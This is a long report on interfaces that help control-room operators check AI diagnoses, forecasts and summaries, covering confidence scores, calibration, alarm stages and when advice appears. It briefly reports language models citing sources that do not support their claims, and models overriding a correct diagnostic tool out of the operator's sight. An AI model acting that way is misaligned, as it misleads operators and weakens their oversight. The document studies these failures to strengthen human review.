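The screen should also show an observation that would prove the diagnosis wrong, with a specific instrument and number, such as "wrong if the safety system's thermometers read above 175 °C". Forecasts are harder to check this way because the deciding observation comes too late. A forecast of electricity demand at 6 p.m. could include a value for 3 p.m., which the operator can check first. The operator should put little trust in the forecast if the earlier value is wrong, though the forecast for 6 p.m. may still be wrong even if the earlier value is right.

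Short statements in fixed fields are quicker to check than prose. The operator learns where to find the evidence against a diagnosis and can easily see when that field is empty. If a paragraph leaves out that evidence, the omission is harder to notice.

Finally, the system should record what the AI read. Dvorackova (2026) explains in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because it depends on data, configurations, policies and models that can answer differently each time. Running the AI again after an incident may therefore produce a different diagnosis. The record must preserve the timestamped readings exactly as the AI received them, the documents it retrieved, the versions of the model and its instructions, and the exact output on the operator's screen.

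Investigators need all of that, but an operator with two minutes needs only one line, such as "Not read: cooling-water flow, safety system", which shows where there might be independent evidence. The times of the readings matter too, because if a diagnosis is based on readings from four minutes ago, the reactor may have warmed by eight degrees since then.

### The faulty-thermometer screen, before and after

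In the "before" version, the invented plant's AI has a screen of its own, with one paragraph on it:

> The main reactor thermometer appears to have failed. Feed conditions are stable and the cooling system is running at full capacity, so a real temperature rise is unlikely. The same thermometer read high twice last year. The reactor is operating normally and no action is needed.

The paragraph presents a command to a valve as a fact about the cooling. It has no links and does not mention the warm return water. An operator who doubts it has to decide what to look for, then open the cooling display and the safety system's display.

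In the "after" version, the diagnosis appears on the ordinary reactor screen, next to the thermometer:

- **Diagnosis:** main thermometer faulty. No action needed.
- **Assumes:** cooling valve open (command only).
- **Against:** return water 47 °C, normally 40 °C.
- **Wrong if:** safety thermometers above 175 °C. Now 180 °C.
- **Not read:** cooling-water flow, safety system.

A graph on the right shows all the temperature readings rising together, with the reactor pressure below it. Selecting "cooling valve open" shows the command and the measured flow side by side. Ordinary software fills in the "now 180 °C" directly from the safety system and marks the line because the prediction has failed.

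The paragraph takes about 12 seconds to read. If each display takes ten seconds to open and each of three readings takes three seconds, the check takes 41 seconds. The new version takes about eight seconds to read, and the same three readings take nine, for a total of 17 seconds. Either version can be checked in two minutes, but only the new one can be checked in 20 seconds.

If the thermometer really were faulty, its line would separate from the others and the prediction would hold, so the operator could accept the diagnosis just as quickly. These times are assumed, and a trial might show that operators skip the lower lines.

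### Reviewing text from a language model

A colleague's note may become vague where the colleague was unsure. But a language model can write as fluently about an event it invented as about a real one, so its style gives the reader little warning.

Contradictions in an AI's explanation can still help people notice an error. Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions using prepared answers from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so an operator who waits for one will miss most errors of this kind.

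Links to sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones. But people seldom followed the links, so the mere presence of links may have affected how they judged the answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust, and that trust was lower when people checked the citations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it look more authoritative, and a link can be either, depending on whether anyone opens it.

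Language models also cite real documents that do not support the claims they are cited for. Kim and colleagues mention earlier evaluations that found this to be common in AI search engines, and they saw such faults in their own studies. In a shift summary, "Pump B returned to service at 14:10" might cite a log entry that reads "Pump B ready for test, 14:10". The interface can put the entry under the sentence, so the operator sees the difference in a few seconds. Ordinary software should copy the entry from the log, because a model that retypes it could repeat the mistake.

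Highlighting the relevant source text makes an AI output faster to check, but only for some claims. In an example from Fok and Weld, a highlighted sentence shows where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighted praise from a film review, however, can support the wrong conclusion if the review ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting would therefore work much better for a claim like "Pump B returned to service" than for "the shift was uneventful".

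Links from a summary to its source can't show the operator a fact that the summary leaves out. Suppose an AI condenses a shift log of 60 entries, each 12 words long, into eight linked sentences. At five seconds per link, the operator can check every sentence in 40 seconds. But to be sure that nothing important is missing, the operator has to read all 720 words of the log, which takes three minutes, so the summary saves no time.

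An easier safeguard is to list the important entries not used in the summary. Engineers would define "important" in advance with fixed rules, such as any high-priority alarm or any safety equipment out of service. If six unused entries meet the rules, the operator can read them in 18 seconds. The list will miss an entry that mattered for a reason nobody foresaw, but it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own omission.

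Chatbots for nuclear plant staff raise the same problems. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible chat window for VIPER, a tool that helps staff diagnose equipment and plan maintenance. Operators could ask it about the state of the plant instead of gathering the readings themselves. The software could retrieve plant documents, such as condition reports, and check the model's answers against them. Yamani and colleagues warn that too much retrieved material can bury the important message, so adding sources can eventually make answers harder to check. They were still running experiments on colour-coded outputs and proposed others on how operators explore and check a chatbot's answers.

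Those experiments are needed because most research on source links has used general-knowledge questions. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier work in which checking sources helped people judge when to rely on an AI's answer but did not eliminate overreliance. It concludes that the best way to present sources is still unclear.

### A Korean display for AI diagnoses

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, present one of the most detailed designs for a control room. The two researchers, from South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, put the AI's diagnosis and the means of checking it on a single screen:

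- The main panel names the most likely abnormal state and the procedure for it. Selecting it reveals other possible states.
- A colour-coded panel shows the predicted time until the reactor shuts down automatically.
- A diagram of the plant shows how much each system contributed to the diagnosis.
- A verification panel shows which conditions for starting the procedure are true, and warns of sensors that seem faulty.
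- A shared area shows current values and graphs for whatever the operator selects.

In the example from Cho and Lee's conference slides, the water level is rising in the condenser hotwell, where water collects after the plant's steam has condensed. An operator could go from that diagnosis to the readings behind it without changing screens, which should make the diagnosis much quicker to check.

The design has two weaknesses for review. It hides the alternative diagnoses until the operator asks for them, and an operator who finds the first one convincing may never ask. The sensor warnings also come from an AI model. In the reactor example, such a model might mistakenly mark the main thermometer as faulty, and the verification panel would then seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis. Showing the other thermometers' readings beside the warning would let the operator test it.

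Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display on operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. The trials will need to include wrong diagnoses, because a display that only made operators accept diagnoses faster would still score well if all the diagnoses were correct.

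## Using confidence to decide what gets a closer look

Even with faster checks, the operator in the routine case has only 36 seconds for each of 100 AI outputs, and a few of them need several minutes. Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, such as "faulty thermometer, 90%". Spending the most time on the outputs with the lowest scores works only if most of the errors are among them.

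### What 90% confidence should mean

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the outputs with 90% confidence, 90% should be right, and the same should hold at every other level. Engineers test this by sorting past outputs into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the *expected calibration error*:

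*calibration error = sum over groups of (share of outputs in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)*

Suppose the invented plant's AI gave 80 outputs a confidence of 99%, and 78 of them were right. It gave the other 20 a confidence of 90%, and 17 were right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 1.5 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.2 percentage points.

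*Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) reports that modern deep neural networks are often miscalibrated and describes a simple fix called temperature scaling. A network gives each possible fault a raw score, then converts the scores to percentages by dividing each fault's *e^score* by the sum of *e^score* for all the faults. With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first fault gets 94%. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number before this conversion, and engineers choose that number using past cases. If it is 2, the first fault gets 74%, but the diagnosis stays the same because the faults keep their order.

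Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful for sorting. In the routine case, with five errors in 100 outputs, an AI that gave every output 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the operator find the errors. If the AI could distinguish a group of 20 outputs that contained four of the errors, calibrated scores would average 80% for that group and about 99% for the other 80.

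### Faults the AI has never seen

A calibration test uses past cases, so it provides little evidence about conditions that those cases didn't include. A typical fault classifier divides 100% among the faults on its list. If the invented plant's AI was never trained on a stuck cooling valve, it must divide the 100% among other faults, and "faulty thermometer" may get most of it. Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* that a classifier given a new fault will either name the wrong fault or report that the machine is healthy, which could be worse.

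Engineers therefore separate uncertainty caused by noisy sensors and random variation in the process from uncertainty caused by a lack of relevant training data. According to *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025), a diagnosis can be reliable despite noise but is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

One way to detect unfamiliar conditions is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. They should agree on familiar faults, because they all learned from the same examples, but may disagree on a new one. Jalayer and colleagues tested this method and two others on vibration data from motor bearings, including faults that were missing from the training data. On average, all three methods detected a substantial share of the unseen faults, and the groups of networks did best. Even a good detector flags some familiar cases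 and misses some new faults. For example, a detector might give an operator ten needless flags for every 100 familiar outputs and still miss one new fault in five.

### Prediction sets

An AI can also give a list of possible causes instead of a single diagnosis. *Conformal prediction* is a method for deciding how long the list should be. Engineers take past cases with known causes and score how badly the true cause fitted each case, for instance as 100% minus the AI's confidence in that cause. They then find the limit that 95% of those scores stay within. For a new case, the AI lists every cause whose score is within the limit.

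If the limit is 92%, the list includes every cause with at least 8% confidence. Suppose the invented plant's AI gives a faulty thermometer 85%, a stuck cooling valve 11% and a feed problem 4%. The operator sees the first two, which encourages checking more than "faulty thermometer, 85%" would. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) uses average list length to measure uncertainty, so a review queue could put outputs with several possible causes first.

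The method guarantees that the list contains the true cause in about 95% of cases, whatever kind of model produced the scores. But the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix as past ones. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares this assumption to a process being stable and in control. A plant loses that stability in an emergency, so the guarantee may not hold then.

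The guarantee also holds only on average, as *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) notes in its work on a space launcher. If 20 of 1,000 cases are emergencies, the lists could omit the true cause in all 20, include it in the other 980, and still have a success rate of 98%. The lists also can't include a fault that is missing from the AI's set of possible faults.

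### Dividing an hour by confidence

In the simple model of error detection, with *τ* at 60 seconds, an operator who spends 36 seconds on every output catches about 2.3 of the five errors. Suppose the interface flags 20 outputs for low confidence, and these contain four of the errors. The operator spends 150 seconds on each flagged output and 7.5 seconds on each of the others, which still takes 60 minutes. A 150-second check finds an error 92% of the time and a 7.5-second check 12% of the time, so the operator catches about 3.8 errors (4 × 0.92 + 1 × 0.12).

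If the 20 flagged outputs contain only one error, the same rule catches about 1.4 errors, which is worse than ignoring confidence. Randomly flagging 20 outputs would also find one error on average, so the operator has shifted time from the 80 outputs that hold most of the errors to 20 that are no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

A milder split, with 90 seconds for each flagged output and 22.5 seconds for each of the others, is a compromise:

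| Errors among the 20 flagged outputs | Caught with 150 s and 7.5 s | Caught with 90 s and 22.5 s | Caught with 36 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The milder split catches 0.4 fewer errors when the flags are good and 0.6 more when they are useless. It would suit a plant that has only recently started using the scores. To find out how good the flags are, the plant has to check a random sample of unflagged outputs thoroughly. Otherwise nobody will find most of the errors in the unflagged outputs, and the flags will look better than they are.

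Operators can't be relied on to notice a poor signal and ignore it. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with an automated aid. Students whose aid was less accurate than people working alone still followed its advice to some extent, even when they were told after each decision whether they had been right.

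Disagreement between two different models may be a useful signal if the operator can see it. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven language models on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. A conventional diagnostic tool was right 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the language models alone. When the language models saw the tool's diagnosis and gave the final answer, they were right only 77% of the time. They still gave a wrong answer in 140 of the 295 cases where the tool could have corrected them.

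But at least one of the two was right in 93% of cases. By Kim's figures, flagging every disagreement would have sent roughly 40% of cases for a closer look and caught at least 57% of the tool's errors. Disagreement is a much weaker signal than the good flags in the routine case, but flagging it may be better than letting a language model settle it out of the operator's sight.

### Counting the cost of a mistake

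Confidence says how likely an error is, but not how much harm it would do. The expected loss from accepting an output unchecked combines the two:

*expected loss = (1 − confidence) × cost of acting on an error*

Here are two outputs from the invented plant, with costs in minutes of lost work or production:

| AI output | Confidence | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shift summary: pump B back in service at 14:10" | 70% | 5 min | 1.5 min |
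| "Standby cooling line can be shut for maintenance tonight" | 98% | 600 min | 12 min |

An operator who sorted by confidence would spend longer on the summary, although the expected loss from the other output is eight times as large.

The simple model also gives a rough answer to how long each check should last. Let *L* be the expected loss in seconds. A check of *t* seconds saves *L*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)) on average and costs *t*. The difference is greatest when

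*t = τ × ln(L/τ)*

With *τ* at 60 seconds, the ideal check lasts about 24 seconds for the summary and about two and a half minutes for the cooling-line output. If *L* is less than *τ*, no check is worth the time it takes. When the queue is too long for every check to last its ideal time, each second spent on one output is taken from another, where it would have saved more than a second. All the checks should then be shorter, and the least valuable ones should be skipped.

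The formula depends heavily on calibration at high confidence. If the cooling-line output really has a 90% chance of being right, its expected loss is 60 minutes instead of 12. Calibration is also hardest to test in this range, because errors at 98% confidence are rare.

Engineers should decide in advance how serious a mistake would be for each type of equipment and action. An AI that wrongly concludes a thermometer is faulty will also rate that diagnosis as harmless, since it recommends no action. A fixed rule could rate the potential mistake as serious whenever the AI dismisses a high reactor temperature, however confident the AI is. The interface has to show how serious a mistake would be, because people in the vehicle experiments didn't ask for more reasoning when mistakes would be more serious.

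### Choosing evidence for space shuttle controllers

Designers can use the same reasoning to decide which evidence to put on the screen. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, a 1995 conference paper by Horvitz and Barry, describes a method for doing this at NASA's Mission Control in Houston. A computer can easily display information it already has, but operators need time to read it, and in an emergency the delay can do harm. The method therefore values a piece of information by how much it improves the operator's decision, minus the harm from the delay.

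The first step is to calculate the expected value of taking action *a* after a delay of *t*:

*U(a, t) = sum over possible states H of p(H given all the data) × u(a, H, t)*

Here *H* might be a stuck valve or a faulty sensor, and *u* is how good the outcome would be in that state. The net value of showing an extra piece of information *e* is then

*value of e = U(a₁, t₁) − U(a₀, t₀)*

where *a₀* is the best action for someone who has seen only the current display, and *t₀* is the time needed to read it. The other pair, *a₁* and *t₁*, are the action and reading time once *e* is on the screen too. The computer judges both actions using all the data, including data it does not display.

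Suppose that in the invented plant, an automatic shutdown costs 100 units, opening the standby cooling line needlessly costs 20, and each extra second of reading costs 0.2. The computer has all the data and estimates a 95% chance that a valve is stuck. An operator who has seen only the "faulty thermometer" diagnosis will do nothing, at an expected cost of 95. Reading the measured water flow takes three seconds and leads the operator to open the standby line, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 20 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Showing the flow is therefore worth 93.4 units. The thermometer's fault history takes ten seconds to read and wouldn't change the decision, so showing it is worth −2 units.

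If something went wrong while an engine was firing, the Mission Control engineers who watched the shuttle's thrusters had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole shuttle, and stopping too soon could force it to ditch in the ocean. In 1993 they began using a system called Vista-II, which listed possible faults, including faulty sensors, by probability and possible actions by expected value. Horvitz and Barry then built the display formula into a prototype of its successor, Vista-III, which used colour to highlight the most valuable data.

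They preferred this version of the formula for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, because it assumes the operator will choose the best action given what is on the screen. For training, they proposed a version that predicts what a less experienced person would do with the same information. That version needs a model of the person's beliefs, which takes much more work to build. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the system, but give no measurements of whether the highlighting improved decisions.

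The method works only as well as the computer's model of the faults. Suppose the model gives too little weight to the invented plant's warm return water and puts the chance of a faulty thermometer at 90%. It then calculates an expected loss of 10 units for doing nothing and 18 for opening the standby line. If seeing the return-water temperature would lead the operator to open the line, the computer will give that reading a value of −8 and leave it off the screen, although it is the best evidence against the wrong diagnosis. Horvitz and Barry were still working on how to allow for inaccurate models. They describe highlighting as more conservative than choosing which data to show, and it is safer here because the operator can still see the return-water temperature when the computer doesn't highlight it.

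### What people do with a confidence label

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues varied how much reasoning people saw and whether they saw the system's confidence. The 131 students had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. The advice was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was right at exactly those rates.

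| With confidence shown | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Right advice that people accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice that people rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

People used the labels. They rejected more advice, both right and wrong, when the system was only somewhat confident. Their sensitivity was about the same for both labels, so only their response bias changed. Overall, they did no better than the group without labels. Each group rejected about 73% of the wrong advice. People who saw more of the reasoning were about as likely as the others to be misled by a wrong "highly confident" label.

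The labels were accurate enough that they could have helped more. Four-fifths of the wrong advice was in the half of the missions labeled "somewhat confident", but the students spent less than two seconds longer on those. In the routine case, the whole benefit comes from spending 20 times as long on the doubtful outputs as on the others. The students couldn't do that, because each mission had its own time limit and unused seconds didn't carry over. The experiment is good evidence that a confidence label doesn't improve single decisions, but it didn't test whether labels help people divide an hour among many outputs.

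Earlier results were mixed. In one experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a system that advised them about ice forming on the aircraft. Pilots who saw its confidence change accepted wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice. That worked fairly well because such advice was right only 25% of the time, but it would work badly with an AI whose low-confidence outputs are right 80% of the time.

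### Alarms that state their likelihood

Studies of likelihood alarms come closer to testing how people divide their time. Unlike an ordinary alarm, which is either on or off, a likelihood alarm has at least one stage in between, usually a "warning" that a fault is possible but less certain.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared ordinary alarms with a likelihood system in a simulated chemical plant, where 60 participants had to order chemicals while handling alerts about faulty products. The ordinary alarms were right 43% of the time. The likelihood system split the same alerts into alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and warnings, which were right 29% of the time.

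When participants could check the raw data, those with ordinary alarms checked 92% of the alarms. Those with the likelihood system checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms. The likelihood group made no more wrong decisions about the alerts than the other group and completed more orders. Sorting by confidence is meant to produce this behaviour. However, each check took one click and always showed whether the alert was correct. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more demanding, and likelihood alarms no longer had an advantage.

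If people can't check alerts, they tend to ignore the weaker ones. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students alarms with two, three or four stages, counting "normal" as a stage. With four stages, the students acted on all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 18 amber warnings, but on only one of the 34 yellow warnings, even though about six of the 34 were real. Extra stages reduced needless repairs but not missed faults, which usually matter more for safety.

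More than two stages may not be necessary. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, found that people missed the fewest faults with a two-stage alarm that went off only on stronger evidence. Such an alarm misses more faults, so people must have made up for this by ignoring fewer of its alerts. For a review queue, a single "check this" flag with a well-chosen threshold could work as well as several levels of confidence.

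Ignoring an unlikely fault can also make the next one harder to diagnose. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012), 60 students dealt with two possible faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured steam generator tube. Students with three-stage alarms were much better at telling real alerts from false ones and somewhat better at diagnosis. But they tended to ignore warnings, which were right only 10% of the time. A broken steam line could make the readings for the tube misleading, so students who didn't check for one couldn't know whether to trust those readings. An output that affects how operators interpret other outputs therefore deserves a check even when the fault it reports is unlikely.

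### Numbers, words and colours

An interface can show confidence as a number, a word or a colour. Tatasciore and colleagues chose words because they take less effort to interpret than numbers, and cite earlier research in which people judged about equally well with either. But people may not know where one category ends and the next begins, so the researchers had to teach the students what each label meant. They also describe work by Bartlett and McCarley, who tried a numerical rating, a ratio such as 39:1 and a percentage on a simple task with coloured dots. None of the formats improved people's use of the advice.

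The four-stage likelihood-alarm experiments paired colours with words, such as amber with "probably too high", so their results can't show which helped. Control room designers have a reason to avoid colour. If red and yellow are reserved for alarms, operators could mistake a yellow AI output for a problem with the plant when the doubt is only about the AI.

A short word followed by its track record is probably the best way to show confidence, such as "Doubtful: 8 in 10 like this were right". The operator can act quickly on the word and use the track record to avoid rejecting every doubtful output. The interface should mark separately how serious an error would be, because one combined score would hide whether an output needs attention for being doubtful or for being dangerous. If the AI detects conditions that were missing from its training data, the interface should show "unfamiliar conditions"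 instead of a confidence rating, because there is no track record to support one.

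## When advice appears and how it is accepted

The interface strongly influences whether operators look at the evidence before they read the AI output. It can show the output at once, ask for the operator's own judgement first, wait for a request, or delay the output. An operator who starts with the diagnosis "main thermometer faulty" may never look at the safety system's thermometers, though looking at them first would have made the operator suspicious of it. The interface also determines what counts as acceptance, which may be a click, a countdown that runs out, or no response at all.

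### Why the first answer has so much pull

In anchoring, people start from the answer in front of them and adjust away from it as they find reasons to. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop too early, and even earlier under a deadline.

Suppose the AI gives a 90% chance that the thermometer is faulty, and the warm return water lowers an operator's estimate by 30 percentage points. An operator who started from the AI's figure ends at 60% and leaves the reactor alone, while one who saw the same reading but started undecided, at 50%, ends at 20% and opens the standby cooling line.

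Making a judgement before seeing the AI output gives operators a starting point other than the AI's conclusion. It also makes them look at the plant before they know that conclusion, and gives them something to compare with the output. If the judgement and the output disagree, at least one is wrong, and the output needs a closer look.

The operator's own first answer can become an anchor too. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a pathology study, examines what happens when an inaccurate AI output reinforces a person's mistaken opinion. An operator who already suspects the thermometer will probably feel more certain if the AI also identifies it as the problem.

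### Advice before or after looking

Rieger and Manzey (2022) tested the order of advice and inspection in two luggage-screening experiments. People inspected X-ray images for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. The aid gave its advice before the person's own inspection in the first experiment and after it in the second.

When the advice came first, having less time made people less accurate with or without an aid, but it affected only those working alone when the advice came second. The order varied between experiments, not within one, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed. The results are still a good reason to let people under time pressure look at the material themselves before they read the advice.

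Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, although Tunstall and Rice describe earlier work in which it did when the aid was highly reliable. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. In a yes-or-no task, this happens only if people overrule right advice more often than they correct wrong advice.

Human review can be worthwhile even when it reduces the number of correct decisions. In the routine case, the discerning reviewer rejects four of the five wrong outputs and seven of the 95 right ones, making 92 correct decisions, against 95 for the AI alone. The reviewer prevents four accepted errors but adds seven needless rejections, so the plant is better off with the reviewer if accepting an error does more than 1.75 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

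The comparison also depends on what information the person and the AI each have. A luggage screener examines the same bag as the aid, but an operator can check instruments whose readings the AI never received. Still, the result undermines the idea that adding a person always makes a decision safer. If operators have no independent evidence and both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful, a hurried review may well do more harm than good.

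### The price of answering first

Two experiments with a more demanding task measured how much time answering first takes. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked members of the public to prescribe medicine to imaginary aliens. Each alien had its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine earned a full mark, and a second-best one earned half. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

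One group saw the advice with the puzzle, and another saw it after giving a first answer. A third group got a random mix of advice before, advice after and no advice, and a smaller group never got any. Under time pressure, participants had a 60-second countdown for each alien and another 20 seconds to reconsider after a first answer.

The first experiment had 159 participants, who worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between timed and untimed. In the timed shifts, people who saw the advice first took 39 seconds per alien, and people who answered before seeing it took 56. Accuracy under time pressure was 75% for advice second, 72% for advice first, 65% for the mixed group and 59% for people who never had advice. People who had worked a timed shift stayed fast in later untimed shifts. Operators could likewise keep their rushed habits after a busy period ends.

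Because of this carry-over, each of the 316 participants in the second experiment was either timed or untimed for a full 20 minutes. Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when another was better.

| Advice | Time, untimed | Overreliance, untimed | Time, timed | Overreliance, timed | Accuracy, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 s | – | 44 s | – | 51% |
| Before answering | 76 s | 41% | 41 s | 59% | 74% |
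| After a first answer | 79 s | 36% | 55 s | 44% | 76% |
| Mixed | 76 s | 50% | 54 s | 44% | 73% |

Without timers, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster and overrelied on it more, but their accuracy was about the same. One possible reason is that following a second-best recommendation counted as overreliance but still earned half a mark.

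The better order depends on whether the plant needs faster review or fewer mistakes. In 20 timed minutes, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens and earn 22 marks, while someone who answered first would treat 22 and earn 17. But 40 of every 100 recommendations were flawed, and people followed about 24 of those 40 when the advice came first, compared with 18 when it came second. The extra output is probably worth having for a queue of log summaries, but the six extra mistakes matter more for diagnoses that dismiss a high reactor temperature.

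People also differed consistently in how much they overrelied on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a half that overrelied more and a half that overrelied less, and a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. The half that overrelied less was more accurate than both the AI alone and people without advice, while the other half never outperformed both. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted which half a person would be in.

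On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among the half of participants who overrelied on it. The other half did about as well in either order but took longer when they answered first. This was an exploratory analysis, but it suggests asking only the operators who benefit to judge first. To identify them, a plant would need outputs that it knows to be wrong. It would also have to persuade a crew to accept screens that behave differently for different colleagues.

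### How to divide the time

When an interface asks reviewers for their own answer before showing the AI's, time pressure can affect either the first answer or the final decision. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) limited the time for each separately in spatial-reasoning and counting tasks. The effect of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task. More time for the final decision made people more likely to follow the AI, though they generally kept their first answers.

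A prior judgement can cause underreliance if the operator has no time left to reconsider it. Someone who guesses "stuck valve" after 100 seconds, and then has 20 seconds to take in good evidence of a faulty thermometer, will probably stay with the guess. Experts may also pay less attention to advice after working out their own answer, a concern for which Swaroop and colleagues cite *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues. In that study, answering first did not lengthen the task.

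The simple model of error detection can show roughly whether first judgements are worth the time in the routine queue. Suppose a quick judgement takes 20 seconds and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Judging all 100 outputs takes 33 minutes. The operator will disagree with the AI on about four of its five errors and 19 of its 95 correct outputs, or 23 in total. The remaining 27 minutes allow 70 seconds for each disagreement, and with *τ* at 60 seconds the operator catches about 2.7 errors. An operator who skips the first judgements and spends 36 seconds on every output catches about 2.3.

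That gain is small and easily lost. If only 70% of the quick judgements are right, the operator has 32 disagreements to settle in the same 27 minutes and catches two errors.

For some outputs, operators can't quickly form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. To judge a shift before seeing the AI's summary, they have to read the log, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Alerts pose a different problem, because operators can't form an opinion about a pump they had no reason to look at. The interface can avoid this problem by naming the pump and showing its readings before the AI's conclusion.

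### Steps that force a person to think

A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface step that interrupts a quick, automatic decision, such as asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared this step with two other forcing functions: a button that people had to press to see the advice and a 30-second wait before it appeared.

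The 199 people in the analysis looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others went through one of the three forcing steps, and a comparison group had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
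|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps helped people resist wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the steps must also have led people to miss some questions the AI got right. The three steps did not differ significantly from each other.

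When the AI was wrong, people answered best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The gains also went mostly to people who reported on a short questionnaire that they enjoy demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. However, selective use may make people rely more on the advice. In the untimed half of the second alien experiment, people who got advice first on only some puzzles relied on it more than people who always got it first. This difference disappeared under time pressure.

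Showing advice only on request saves operators from reading outputs they don't need. This works for background information, such as a list of past faults, but not for a warning the operator doesn't know about. An operator who is confidently wrong also has little reason to ask for advice.

A different problem with a deliberate delay is that people may take slowness as a sign of careful thought. During the 30-second wait, people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the researchers expected them to use the time to form their own hypothesis. But NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful. One of the researchers, Tan, told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer could make a model seem more powerful than it is by slowing it down. Participants in the chatbot study were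 under no time pressure, so a delay might affect a hurried operator differently. It would also use up time that a reactor operator may not have.

If the AI needs time to produce a diagnosis, the interface can use that time, without adding any delay, to show operators the raw readings and prompt them for their own judgement.

### When a good first judgement gets lost

A correct first judgement doesn't guarantee a correct decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Unlike RisCanvi, the experiments were about guilt, which participants judged from witness testimony. Half gave their own judgement and then confirmed or modified an AI assessment, and the other half did this in the opposite order.

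The first experiment had 150 participants and three cases, and the AI was wrong in the last one. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave the right answer on their own, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

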